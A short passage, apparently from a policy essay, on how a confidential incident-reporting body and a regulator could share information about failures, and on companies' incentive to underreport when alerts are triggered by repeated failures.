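A state could run both systems, as Wei and Heim suggest, but it would have to decide what information may pass between them. It could protect the report but not the underlying logs, so that the regulator could demand the logs itself. The regulator would still need to know that there were logs worth demanding. The safety body could be required to alert the regulator after a third similar failure, but a company that knew this would have a reason not to report the third.
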